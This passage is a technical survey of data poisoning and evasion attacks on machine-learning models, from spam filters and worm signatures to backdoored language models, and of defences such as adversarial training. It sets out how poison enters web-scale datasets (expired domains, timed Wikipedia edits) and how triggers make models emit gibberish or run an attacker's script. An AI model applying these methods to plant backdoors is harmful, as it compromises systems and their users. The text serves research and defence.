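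Optimised poisoning worked well on small problems. Planted emails making up 15 per cent of the data, added to 100 training emails, raised the error of two linear spam filters to as much as 30 per cent, and that of a network with ten hidden units to 25 per cent. Ten planted digits had no significant effect on a convolutional network with over 450,000 parameters, trained on 1,000 digits. Ten digits optimised against logistic regression raised its error from 2 to 4.3 per cent. Digits designed to poison logistic regression had no effect on the convolutional network.

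### Networks trained on full datasets

Most of these tests used small training sets and added poisoned points one at a time. Lu and colleagues' 2022 attack, TGDA, instead trains a second network to turn clean images into poisoned ones, so it can produce thousands at once. The attack alternates between one step that improves the poison and 20 steps that train the target. The step that improves the poison takes into account how the poison changes the target's parameters. The poisoned images keep their original labels.

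With 3 planted images for every 100 clean ones, TGDA lowered the accuracy of a convolutional network for digits by only 1.11 percentage points, after 75 hours of computation. Back-gradient optimisation took 2,153 hours and lowered it by 0.09 points. ResNet-18, a larger network for the CIFAR-10 photographs, lost 5.54 points.

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, point out that editing the digit network's parameters directly could lower its accuracy by 24.78 points, with a smaller change to the parameters than TGDA's poison had caused. Either the attacks were not good enough, or no small amount of poison could lead training to the parameters that the direct edit produced.

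To find out, they began with a bad model and asked what poison would make training stop there. Training can settle at parameters w only if the gradients cancel:

g(D) + ε·g(P) = 0,

where g(D) and g(P) are the average gradients on the clean and planted data, and ε is the number of planted points per clean one. For logistic regression, this sets a minimum amount of poison. Let t be a planted point's score under the bad model, counted as positive if the model agrees with the point's label. The point's support for the bad model is t/(1 + eᵗ), which is negative if the model gets the point wrong and fades to nothing if the model is already very confident. It is never more than about 0.28. If the clean data pull against the bad model with a strength w·g(D) of 0.14, the attacker needs at least 0.14/0.28 = 0.5 planted points per clean one, wherever they are. Least squares has no such ceiling, because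 a planted point's pull keeps growing with its distance. That is how one point in eleven could reverse the one-weight model.

For networks, reaching a similar threshold is necessary but may not be sufficient. Lu and colleagues also built an attack, Gradient Canceling, which picks a bad model and adjusts the planted images until the two gradients nearly cancel. The attack doesn't require retraining the target at every step. The bad model they chose for ResNet-18 had a threshold of 1.29 planted images per clean image. Far less poison still caused much of the intended accuracy loss, and 0.03 planted images per clean image lowered accuracy by 13.73 points. The table gives the accuracy lost at that rate.

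| Model (clean accuracy) | Flipped labels | TGDA | Gradient Canceling | Gradient Canceling, pixels clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, digits (92.35%) | 1.52 | 2.79 | about 23 | 11.28 |
| Fully connected network, digits (98.04%) | 0.05 | 1.50 | 6.10 | 3.25 |
| Convolutional network, digits (99.13%) | 0.01 | 1.11 | 9.55 | 5.87 |
| ResNet-18, photographs (94.95%) | 0.16 | 5.54 | 13.73 | – |

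Much of Gradient Canceling's improvement over TGDA came from planted images with pixel values outside the range of the clean data. Clipping the values to that range reduced the damage on digits by 39 to 51 per cent. Clipping seems to have an even larger effect on CIFAR-10. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports that Gradient Canceling with 2.5 per cent poison lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point when every planted image must be a valid image.

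### Linear problems that resist poisoning

The one-weight example shows why limits on the planted points matter so much. Suppose that the clean points are at s and −s instead of 1 and −1, and that no planted point may be further than R from zero. With k planted points at R, all labelled −1, the weight turns negative only if

kR > 10s.

If s and R are both 1, the attacker must plant more points than the ten clean ones. If R is 5, three are enough. Moving the classes further apart increases the number needed, and doubling s doubles it.

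*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) proves a result of this kind for normally distributed classes. Linear learners can resist even the best possible attack if the classes are far apart, each class varies little, and the attacker can plant points only from a small set. Low variation helps because fewer examples then lie near the boundary, so a small shift in it does less harm. These conditions largely explain why the same attacks badly damage linear models on some standard datasets but hardly affect them on others.

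It is harder to measure how well one particular prediction resists poisoning. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who can change only training labels and wants to change the classification of one test point. They prove that finding the smallest number of labels the attacker must change is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, so they calculate upper and lower bounds instead.

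### Why deep networks are harder to poison

A linear model has few ways to fit a mislabelled point, so fitting one also moves its boundary for other inputs. A large network can probably learn the planted points as exceptions and classify other inputs much as before. This would explain why flipping 3 per cent of labels had almost no effect on the networks in the table. Even if the poison makes the gradient zero at a bad set of parameters, a network's loss has many points where the gradient is zero, and training may end at a better one.

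The attacker's gradient is also less useful on neural networks. When the training loss is convex, moving a planted point slightly usually changes the trained model smoothly. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* found that the result of training a network can change so erratically that the gradient at one step is little help in predicting the next. To get useful gradients, its attack alters the training procedure, for example by averaging neighbouring values in the network instead of taking the largest, and by scaling down the final outputs. It then computes the exact gradient through the whole training run. This takes considerably more computation than training the network once, and the attack has to repeat it at every step.

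The attacker controlled 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images (2.5 per cent) and could give them any labels and any valid pixel values. Accuracy fell from 92.4 to 78 per cent. A real attacker cannot choose the victim's training procedure, but the same poison also reduced accuracy under a standard one, from 92.8 to 82.6 per cent. The networks had therefore seemed resistant in earlier tests partly because the attacks were weak, as had happened with evasion. The attacker still needed the clean training data, close knowledge of the training procedure and a lot of computing power.

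*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2024) instead starts from attacks on shared training in which the attacker can send false gradients. It looks for data whose gradients imitate those, so the poison should do at most as much damage as the false gradients would.

An attacker can also exploit the way a network's final parameters depend on the route that training takes. *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) targets a weakness of ReLU units. If a unit's weighted sum is negative for every input, both its output and its gradient are zero, so it stops learning. Choosing which 75 digits a network saw first, without changing the data or labels, reduced accuracy after one pass through the data from 92.96 to 91.95 per cent. Adding 200 digits to the 60,000 in the training set, about 0.3 per cent, could leave accuracy 10 points lower after five passes, even though the learner shuffled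 the data. The damage per planted example was far greater than in the CIFAR-10 tests, but Lu and colleagues trained their networks until they stopped improving, while five passes is a short run. The gap might shrink if this network trained for as long.

### Unlearnable data

Poisoning works much better if the attacker can alter nearly every training example. The usual purpose is defensive, since people who publish pictures may want to stop others from training models on them. They make changes too small to spoil the pictures for viewers, hoping that a network trained on the altered pictures will fail on ordinary ones. In the two-level problem, this means there is no clean set D and the owner trains on P alone.

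*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) altered the CIFAR-10 training images with 250 steps of PGD, the evasion attack, against a ResNet-18. A new network trained on the altered images classified only 6.25 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 31.10 per cent when an earlier method was used to poison the images. Guessing would get 10 per cent right, so the network had learned something systematically wrong. Ilyas and colleagues' account of fragile features suggests an explanation. If every dog picture contains faint cat features but keeps the label "dog", a network can learn that those features mean "dog" and then misclassify real cats.

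This is weak evidence about an attacker who controls 3 per cent of the data, because the network would still learn what the features normally mean from the other 97 per cent. Gradient matching, which researchers have used to make data unlearnable, lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by only 6.01 points when Lu and colleagues limited it to 3 planted images per 100 clean ones. Critics have also said that using unlearnable data to protect published pictures gives people a false sense of security.

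## Do backdoors and poisoned language models follow older targeted attacks?

Lowering a deep network's accuracy on all inputs takes a lot of poisoned data and computation, far more than making it err only on inputs the attacker chooses. One way to cause these targeted errors is to plant a feature in the training data and exploit it later, a method researchers first used against much simpler learners.

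### Red herrings in worm signatures

A computer worm spreads by sending other machines a request that exploits a bug in their software. By 2005, researchers had built systems that captured these requests and learned from them a signature, which was a set of byte strings that a network filter could look for. Some worms change most of their bytes with every copy but must keep the strings that trigger the bug. One learner in a system called Polygraph therefore used the strings found in every captured copy as its signature, and the filter blocked any request that contained all of them.

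In *Paragraph*, Newsome, Karp and Song (2006) defeated this learner with "red herrings". The worm's author puts, say, 400 of these meaningless strings into every copy, so the signature comes to require them. The author then leaves one string out, and new copies get through because they no longer match the signature. When the learner captures one of these copies, it removes the missing string from the signature, and the author leaves out another. The signature is useless until the learner has removed all 400 strings. Every captured sample is a worm, so checking the labels would not help. In a real exploit against a web server, the strings fitted into 800 bytes of padding that the attack needed anyway.

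The author has to find out when each new signature comes into use. A randomised version avoids this by including each string with probability p. If there are α strings and the learner has captured s copies, about αp^s strings will occur in all of them by chance. A new copy gets through unless it contains every one of those, which happens with probability

1 − p^(αp^s).

With 400 strings, p = 0.995 and 100 captured copies, the signature contains about 242 strings, and 70 per cent of new copies evade it. A newer learner called Hamsa, which stopped adding strings once false alarms were rare enough, missed 5 per cent in the same setting.

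To estimate the damage, Newsome and colleagues modelled a worm that contacts addresses at random. In their model, a million machines are vulnerable, and the learner monitors 1,000 addresses and updates every filter instantly. Until the learner has a working signature, the worm infects about one in a thousand of the remaining machines for each copy the learner captures. If the learner needs only five copies, it stops the worm after 0.5 per cent of the machines are infected. If it needs 400, the infected share is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 per cent.

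Polygraph's naive Bayes learner resisted red herrings because it set its threshold by the false-alarm rate on normal traffic, so extra strings raised the worm's score without moving the threshold. An attacker can beat it only with strings that also occur in some normal requests. If ten strings occur together in 5 per cent of normal requests, and each copy of the worm contains three of them at random, each string is six times as common in worms as in normal traffic. A normal request with all ten gets a score of 6¹⁰, while a worm gets 6³ times the contribution of its genuine strings. The normal request scores higher unless the genuine strings contribute a factor of at least 6⁷, or about 280,000. The learner must either block those normal requests or let every worm through.

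### From a missing feature to a trigger

A backdoor causes errors when the planted feature is present, whereas a red herring attack causes them when it is absent. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered customers who pay someone else to train a network, or who download one and adapt it. A dishonest trainer can supply a network that performs as well as an honestly trained one on the customer's validation data but makes errors the trainer chose on inputs with a trigger. They demonstrated this on handwritten digits and US street signs. An attacker who can only contribute data can plant a similar backdoor by adding the trigger to some training images and giving them the desired wrong label.

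Both attacks survive ordinary testing because the captured worms all contain the red herrings and the customer's validation images don't contain the trigger. But a red herring stops working soon after the attacker uses it, because the defender can correct the signature with the next captured copy. A backdoor can last much longer, since training on ordinary inputs does little to remove it.

A linear spam filter can have a backdoor too. Suppose a spammer sends 50 harmless messages containing the made-up word "xqz", which appears in no other message, and the owner correctly marks them as legitimate. Naive Bayes filters commonly add one to each count to avoid dividing by zero, so if the two classes are the same size, the word's weight is −ln(51/1), or about −3.9. Adding "xqz" to the toy message with "viagra" and "free" lowers its score from 3.2 to −0.7, so it passes. This is a version of the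 causative integrity attack that Barreno and colleagues described in 2006.

Some backdoors need a more flexible model than a linear filter. In a linear filter, a trigger shifts every score by the same amount, so the same trigger cannot both turn spam into legitimate mail and turn legitimate mail into spam. To change a message's label, it also has to outweigh all the other evidence in the message. A network can learn to respond to the trigger differently depending on the rest of the input.

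Learned features also let the attacker use a fainter trigger. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, compared a linear classifier with a single neuron that also squares one learned feature. Let π be the poisoned fraction and α the trigger strength needed for a given success rate. For small π, they proved that

α ∝ π^(−1/2) for the linear classifier, and α ∝ π^(−1/4) for the neuron.

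With a hundredth of the poison, the linear classifier needs a trigger ten times as strong, and the neuron needs one about three times as strong. Accuracy on clean inputs hardly changes in either case. In tests on three image datasets, networks that learned their features also needed a weaker trigger than networks whose features stayed fixed. However, according to *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), poisoning a larger fraction of the training data can make a linear model trained with squared loss respond less to a trigger that is already strong.

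### Correct labels and learned features

An owner who inspects the training images may notice a stop sign labelled as a speed limit. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that avoids this risk by using correctly labelled poison images. The attack also needs no trigger, because it targets one particular test image.

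Suppose the attacker wants the network to classify a certain photograph of a dog, t, as a fish. The attacker takes an ordinary photograph of a fish, b, and looks for the image x that

minimises ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

Here f(x) is the features that the network computes just before its final layer, and β sets how closely x must resemble the fish. The resulting image looks like a fish, so anyone would label it "fish", but its features nearly match those of the dog. A final layer trained to classify x as a fish will probably classify the dog as a fish too.

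One poisoned image was enough under transfer learning, where the owner keeps the earlier layers of an existing network and trains only a new final layer. If the owner trains the whole network, the earlier layers can change until the poisoned image and the target image no longer have similar features. Shafahi and colleagues then needed about 50 poisoned images, each with a faint copy of the target image blended in.

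The focused attack on SpamBayes is a close classical counterpart to clean-label poisoning of image classifiers. In both, the poison is correctly labeled (the SpamBayes messages really were spam) and shares features with one target. But SpamBayes used words as features, so anyone who opened the spam could see the words taken from the target. A neural network learns its features, so a poison image can match the target's features and still look like something else to a person.

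The attacker in *Poison Frogs!* has to know the network's features. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu and colleagues, 2019) developed a version for networks the attacker cannot inspect. *MetaPoison* (2020) returned to the two-level optimisation problem and found an approximation that worked on networks trained from scratch. Muñoz-González and colleagues had concluded from attacks based on the same kind of problem that networks resist poisoning better than other learners. However, they had tried to raise the overall error, whereas *MetaPoison* tried to change the network's answer for one image.

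An attacker can also plant a backdoor without changing any labels. *Checkerboard* (2026) added a pattern of 10 levels on the 0-to-255 scale to a single CIFAR-10 training image and kept its correct label. At test time, the same pattern caused the chosen error 74 per cent of the time, and a pattern of 15 levels did so 96 per cent.

### Getting poison into the data

A spammer can add messages to a spam filter's training set by sending mail, but the filter's owner still decides their labels. The text used to pretrain a language model has no separate labels. The model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so whoever writes a document supplies both the input and the answer. The hard part for the attacker is getting the document into the training set.

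Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined ten large datasets and described two ways to guarantee that an attacker's examples enter the training data. The first exploits datasets distributed as lists of web addresses, from which each user has to download the images. Some of the domains have expired since the curators compiled the list, so an attacker can buy one and serve different images from the ones the curators saw. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the cost of controlling 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images, at about $60.

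The second attack exploits regular snapshots, such as those of Wikipedia. An attacker who can predict when the snapshot will reach a page edits the page just before. The snapshot keeps the edit even if a moderator undoes it soon afterwards. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's tokens this way. According to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), that would be about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a typical pretraining dataset.

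These attacks reach more models at once than emails sent to poison a spam filter, because many developers use the same datasets. But the attacker usually can't see how a developer later filters or mixes the data.

### The 250-document study

Earlier tests of pretraining poisoning assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1 per cent. For a large model, the attacker would have to poison an implausible number of documents. Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere instead kept the number of poisoned documents fixed and increased the size of the model and its dataset.

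They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models.

Souly and colleagues began each poisoned document with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then added a made-up trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. They wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They measured this by perplexity, which is high when each token is hard to predict from the previous ones, and counted the attack as a success if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

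The attack failed on every size of model with 100 poisoned documents but worked on all of them with 250, when perplexity had risen by more than 200 at the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's standard training data and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. The backdoor also tended to appear after training on a similar number of poisoned documents, regardless of model size.

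In this experiment, the models with the most clean data were also the largest, and larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may have cancelled out the effect of the extra clean data. At a fixed model size, the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. The fine-tuning tests, which further trained a finished model on a smaller dataset, give better evidence because they varied the clean data a hundredfold. Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German after a trigger, using 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. At each size, the success rate passed 80 per cent with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. A curve they fitted to the results implies that a hundredfold larger dataset requires only about five more poisoned examples. They found the same pattern when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger.

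Earlier researchers had also planted backdoors with few examples, and *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) mentions cases that took only tens. The new evidence was that the number needed hardly changed as the amount of clean data grew. It did vary with the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and ranged from 20 to 90 poisoned examples for GPT-3.5-turbo.

Anthropic acknowledges that the result may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. It also argues that attackers' main difficulty is getting a page into the dataset at all, rather than the number of documents they can add, because an attacker who gets one page in can make it longer.

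The backdoors were also fairly easy to remove. Further training on clean text weakened them slowly. Souly and colleagues also trained some of their German-switching models to answer German questions in English, to imitate safety training. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples cut the success rate to below 30 per cent, and for the open model Pythia, 2,000 examples cut it almost to zero. A developer who doesn't know about the backdoor might not be able to train against the planted behaviour this directly.

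### Why a count can be enough

The classical analyses measured poison as a fraction of the training data because the planted data had to outweigh genuine data about the same inputs. This held in Kearns and Li's proof and for the anomaly detector's mean, so an attacker needed twice as much poison when there was twice as much genuine data.

When a trigger never occurs in genuine data, the planted messages have no genuine examples to outweigh. The weight of "xqz" stays at −ln(51/1) whether the filter has 5,000 clean messages of each class or 5 million, because only the 50 planted messages contain the word. Reversing the weight of "thesis" would take more planted messages as the data grow, because more genuine messages would contain that word.

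The Kearns-Li bound also concerns the error on inputs from the ordinary distribution. A model with a backdoor makes almost no extra errors on those inputs, because they almost never contain the trigger. It fails when the attacker supplies the trigger at test time, which changes the distribution. A backdoor planted by poisoning 0.00016 per cent of the training data is therefore consistent with the bound.

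The fraction still matters for damage to a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained language models on data with various fractions ε of corrupted text and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. It followed approximately

Δ ≈ C·ε^a,

where C and a depended on the model's size and how long it had trained. They proved that a would generally be 2 if the best parameters changed smoothly with ε, so that a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, which they attribute to rare but informative examples in the data. Either way, a fixed number of corrupted documents does less and less harm to general quality as the dataset grows.

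The "xqz" arithmetic explains only part of what happens in a network, where all inputs share the same parameters and clean training can overwrite what the network learned from poisoned examples. Seddik and Seddik's theory also doesn't predict that a constant number of poisoned examples is enough, because clean inputs in their model vary in the direction of the trigger and dilute its effect. If the number of poisoned examples stays the same while the dataset grows twentyfold, the linear classifier needs a trigger 4.5 times as strong and the neuron needs one 2.1 times as strong. Large models are better at learning from few examples, which may offset this dilution.

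### Harder behaviours need more poison

Later experiments support the importance of the number of poisoned examples, but 250 is not always enough. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times to make hidden calls to software tools after a trigger. A run counted as successful if the trigger worked at least 90 per cent of the time. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common only from about 1,000. Some runs with 750 failed even when the poisoned examples made up 49 per cent of the data, and near the boundary the outcome depended on the random seed. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a much narrower test of dilution than the one on GPT-3.5-turbo.

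*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data with clean data can strengthen the poison's effect. The kind of clean data matters as well as the amount. In the paper's experiments with a German-language backdoor, the clean data were sequences of numbers. Mixing in general instructions and answers weakened the backdoor, and replacing all the number sequences with them removed it.

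In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a more dangerous behaviour, in which a model operating a computer's command line downloads and runs an attacker's script when a trigger appears. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned, and then gave the models ordinary clean training in following instructions and using tools. They counted an attack on a prompt as successful if the model issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts.

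| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path containing a company's name | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare string of characters | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

Larger models were more vulnerable even though all three had seen the same data, which fits the idea that larger models learn more from each poisoned document. The file-path trigger worked equally well with paths that were not in the poisoned documents, so the models had learned a general pattern. A word-based filter would respond only to the exact words planted in its training data.

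The clean training at the end did not remove these backdoors, possibly because it contained nothing aimed at the planted behaviour, unlike Souly and colleagues' simulated safety training. Another possible reason is that there was far more poison, roughly 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500 documents with the rare string, ten times as many as in the gibberish study, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the command on just 1.4 per cent of prompts. That figure comes from a single training run, and a run with twenty times as much poison gave 0.8 per cent.

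## Which defences against evasion carried over?

Dalvi and colleagues published a defence in the same 2004 paper as their attack on naive Bayes. Their adversary-aware filter allows for the possibility that a message is a disguised version of another one. In place of the usual probability of seeing a message x′ in spam, it uses

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam),

where the sum runs over every message x that the cheapest attack would turn into x′. It includes x′ itself only if the spammer would have sent that message unchanged.

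In the toy filter, adding "meeting", "thesis" and "regards" lowered the advertisement's score to −0.1. Removing any one of those words would raise the score to at least 0.7, and the filter would block the message. This is always true of messages from a spammer who adds no more words than necessary. The adversary-aware filter therefore adds the probabilities of the undisguised versions, which makes the message look much more like spam.

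On Ling-Spam, adding words got all 481 spam messages past naive Bayes, but the adversary-aware filter missed only 93, one fewer than naive Bayes missed with no attack. When the attack replaced words with synonyms, the adversary-aware filter missed 164. Neither filter blocked more than two of the 2,412 legitimate messages.

The spammer in this test knew the original filter completely but didn't know about the defence, which Lowd and Meek considered unrealistic. Judging by the formula, a real spammer could get round the defence by adding more good words than necessary. If the extra words brought the toy message's score to −1.5, it would still pass with any one good word removed, even "thesis". An attack that added only the words it needed would never have produced this message, so the defence has no effect on it. The sum also leaves out any blocked message that a spammer could easily disguise,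 on the assumption that the spammer would have disguised it. Applied literally, the formula would make the filter let an undisguised advertisement through.

### Retraining on real attacks

The only defence that Lowd and Meek found to work was retraining the filter often. They added good words to the spam in 5,000 of their Hotmail test messages, then put these messages into the training set, duplicated to give them more weight. To test the retrained filters, they added good words to the spam in another 5,000 messages. Before retraining, good words had got most of the blocked spam past both filters, but afterwards the filters blocked at least 99.8 per cent as much spam as they had with no attack.

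The test favoured the defence. The spammer drew words from the same list of 1,000 before and after retraining, and Lowd and Meek chose the number of duplicates that gave the best results on test data. In *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks* (2008), Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge confirmed that retraining helps but warned that it works only while spammers keep using the same words. When they trained filters on spam with 30 or more good words added, adding more good words to a message made the filters more likely to catch it. A spammer would notice this and switch to new words.

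Dalvi and colleagues simulated many rounds of a contest between a spammer and a spam filter, and it never settled. Words that the spammer used heavily in one round became evidence of spam in the next. The spammer then dropped them, so they soon counted as evidence of legitimate mail again.

Other researchers used game theory, treating the filter and the attacker as players with known goals, and proved conditions under which exactly one stable pair of strategies exists. Biggio and Roli doubt that these strategies describe real attackers, who don't play by fixed rules and may have different goals from those the model assumes. The calculations also require a lot of computation when there are large datasets and many features.

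### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts the contest between attacker and defender inside a single training run. Madry and colleagues wrote it as the problem of finding parameters w that

minimise the average of max loss(w; x + η, y), with no pixel of η larger than ε.

For each batch of images, the training program runs PGD against the current network and then updates the network on the altered images. The attack changes whenever the network does, so learning to recognise a fixed set of alterations isn't enough. With ten PGD steps per batch, each update takes eleven gradient computations instead of one.

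Biggio and Roli see little difference between this and the retraining idea of 2004, apart from the kind of model. One practical difference is that image researchers fix the attack budget in advance. A spammer can try words that the filter's owner did not expect, but a limit of ε per pixel covers every pattern of change within that limit. The defence may still fail against other kinds of change, as it did for the boosted trees that Kantchelian and colleagues had trained to resist changes to a few pixels.

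The standard test uses CIFAR-10 images and lets an attacker change each colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. The best on this test classified 75.28 per cent of images correctly under attack and 93.6 per cent without one. Ordinary networks get almost nothing right under such an attack, but the best of them classifies 99.5 per cent of unaltered images correctly, so the robust model makes about 13 times as many mistakes on those images as the best ordinary network.

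| Images and limit on the change | Average accuracy under attack | Average accuracy without attack | Points lost against the same architecture with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels per value | 53.4% | 87.5% | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance 0.5 | 76.4% | 91.8% | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 8 levels per value | 32.1% | 66.6% | 14.0 |
| ImageNet (large photographs), 4 levels per value | 46.7% | 73.1% | 8.5 |

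The last column covers only the 90 models for which Bunzel could find an ordinary version of exactly the same architecture.

The model with 75.28 per cent may no longer be the best. Bunzel's CIFAR-10 entries end in 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a different network first. The 75.28 per cent also depends partly on an addition called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features. *MeanSparse* (2024) tests an attack designed to avoid those features. This attack reduced accuracy more than ordinary PGD did, though MeanSparse still gave some benefit. The leaderboard's attack makes no such adjustment, so the true figure may be somewhat lower.

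Adversarial training has improved partly because of more data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports adversarial training with up to 50 million synthetic ones. On ImageNet, the paper's best network reached 55.53 per cent accuracy under attack and 76.86 per cent without an attack.

### Judging parts of a message separately

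Spam filters had the same conflict between robustness and accuracy. Jorgensen and colleagues tried to prevent good words from outweighing bad ones by dividing each message into groups of words. Their best version used three groups: words typical of spam, words typical of legitimate mail, and neutral words. The filter blocked a message if any group looked like spam. This is called multiple-instance learning, because each message counts as several examples.

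In the toy filter, the group containing "viagra" and "free" scores 3.2, including the starting score, however many good words the spammer puts in the other group. However, good words also stop helping legitimate mail. A real invitation that contains "free" and "meeting" scores −0.9 as a whole, but "free" alone scores 0.2, so the filter would block the invitation. Training can correct some of these mistakes by adjusting the weights.

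Jorgensen and colleagues added up to 500 good words to half the test spam and set each filter so that 90 per cent of what it blocked was spam.

| Filter | Spam caught, no attack | Spam caught, 500 good words in half of it |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 50.0% |
| Linear SVM | 98.4% | 53.1% |
| Logistic regression | 98.6% | 56.7% |
| Multiple-instance, message cut in half | 97.2% | 67.3% |
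| Multiple-instance, words grouped by type | 96.3% | 92.7% |

Cutting messages in half worked less well. The spammer could defeat it by scattering good words through the text, which reduced the share of spam caught to 50.6 per cent. Only half of the spam contained these words, so a figure near 50 per cent suggests that almost all of the disguised half got through.

Grouping words by type needs some information from the good words. A logistic regression filter that ignored every word typical of legitimate mail was immune to the attack but never caught more than 72.3 per cent of spam. When an attacker knew the best multiple-instance filter's training data and features and added every useful good word to all the spam, the filter still caught 74.3 per cent of it, but 22.8 per cent of what it blocked was legitimate. Jorgensen and colleagues considered the filter defeated for practical purposes.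 They didn't test misspelled bad words, which would remove evidence from the group of words that the defence relies on.

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar et al., 2023) applies a similar rule to language models. The defence erases parts of a prompt, runs a safety filter on each shortened version, and treats the whole prompt as harmful if the filter flags any of them. Suppose an attacker appends up to 20 tokens to a harmful prompt. If the defence tries erasing the last token, the last two, and so on up to 20, one of the shortened versions will be the original prompt, so the added tokens don't help the attacker. As with spam, checking more versions makes the defence more likely to flag a harmless message.

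### Robust optimisation

A linear classifier can train against the worst bounded change without generating any attacks. Let its score be g(x) = w·x + b, and let y be +1 or −1. An SVM's hinge loss on the example is max(0, 1 − y·g(x)). If an attacker adds a change η of size at most ε, the score moves by w·η. The largest possible move against the correct label is

ε‖w‖*,

where ‖w‖*, the dual norm, is the largest value of w·η for any change of size 1. The worst loss is therefore

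max(0, 1 − y·g(x) + ε‖w‖*).

The dual norm depends on how the budget measures size. If every feature may change by up to ε, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, as in the dense attack on digits. If the budget limits the total change across features, the attacker should put all of it into one feature, so the dual norm is the largest absolute weight. If the budget is Euclidean, the dual norm is the Euclidean length of w. For the five words in the toy filter, these values are 7.5, 3.0 and 3.8.

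Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2009), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, showed that ordinary SVM training already solves a problem of this kind. Suppose the attacker has one budget c to share among all the training examples, and that no linear classifier can separate the two classes completely. Whatever the weights are, at least one example is then on the wrong side of the boundary, and its loss rises by ‖w‖* for every unit of budget spent on it. No other way of spending the budget does more damage. The worst total loss is

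Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ·g(xᵢ)) + c‖w‖*,

which is the ordinary loss plus a penalty on large weights. Designers had added such penalties to stop classifiers from memorising their training data, and were also protecting them against small changes to the input.

According to Biggio and Roli, this result let researchers replace slow game-theoretic methods with a well-chosen penalty. But the protection is limited, as Lowd and Meek found when they strengthened the penalty on their maximum entropy filter.

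There is no such formula for a deep network. Its weights act on learned features, which change with the input, so the most harmful direction differs from one image to the next. Close to an image, a perturbation of size ε can raise the loss by about ε times the dual norm of the loss gradient, and some designers penalise that gradient directly. But the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the slope further away, because the loss can be flat at an image and steep right next to it.

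Multiplying the maximum magnification of each layer gives a valid upper limit on how much a network can magnify a change, but the limit is often too high to be useful. If ten layers can each double a change, the limit is 1,024 times, although no real input may come close to it. PGD, by contrast, may miss the worst change and so underestimate the worst loss. Adversarial training with PGD therefore gives no guarantee, even against changes within the budget used in training.

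### Even weights

A spammer who can change only a few words needs words with large weights, so another defence spreads the weight over many words. In the toy filter, three good words were enough to cancel a score of 3.2. If no good word could have a weight below −0.4, the spammer would need eight to bring the score down to 0.

The weights of bad words need a limit too. Otherwise the spammer could misspell "viagra" and would then need only one good word. In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) trained linear classifiers on the assumption that an attacker deletes the K most useful features from every example. With K at 1, training scores the toy advertisement as if "viagra" were missing. The resulting score of 0.2 is inside the margin, so training has to give more weight to the advertisement's other words.

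In *Feature Weighting for Improved Classifier Robustness*, Kołcz and Teo (2009) used simpler methods to make text classifiers depend less on a few strong words. One method is to train a classifier, scale down the features with the largest weights, and train again. A scaled-down feature needs a larger weight to have the same effect, but training penalizes large weights.

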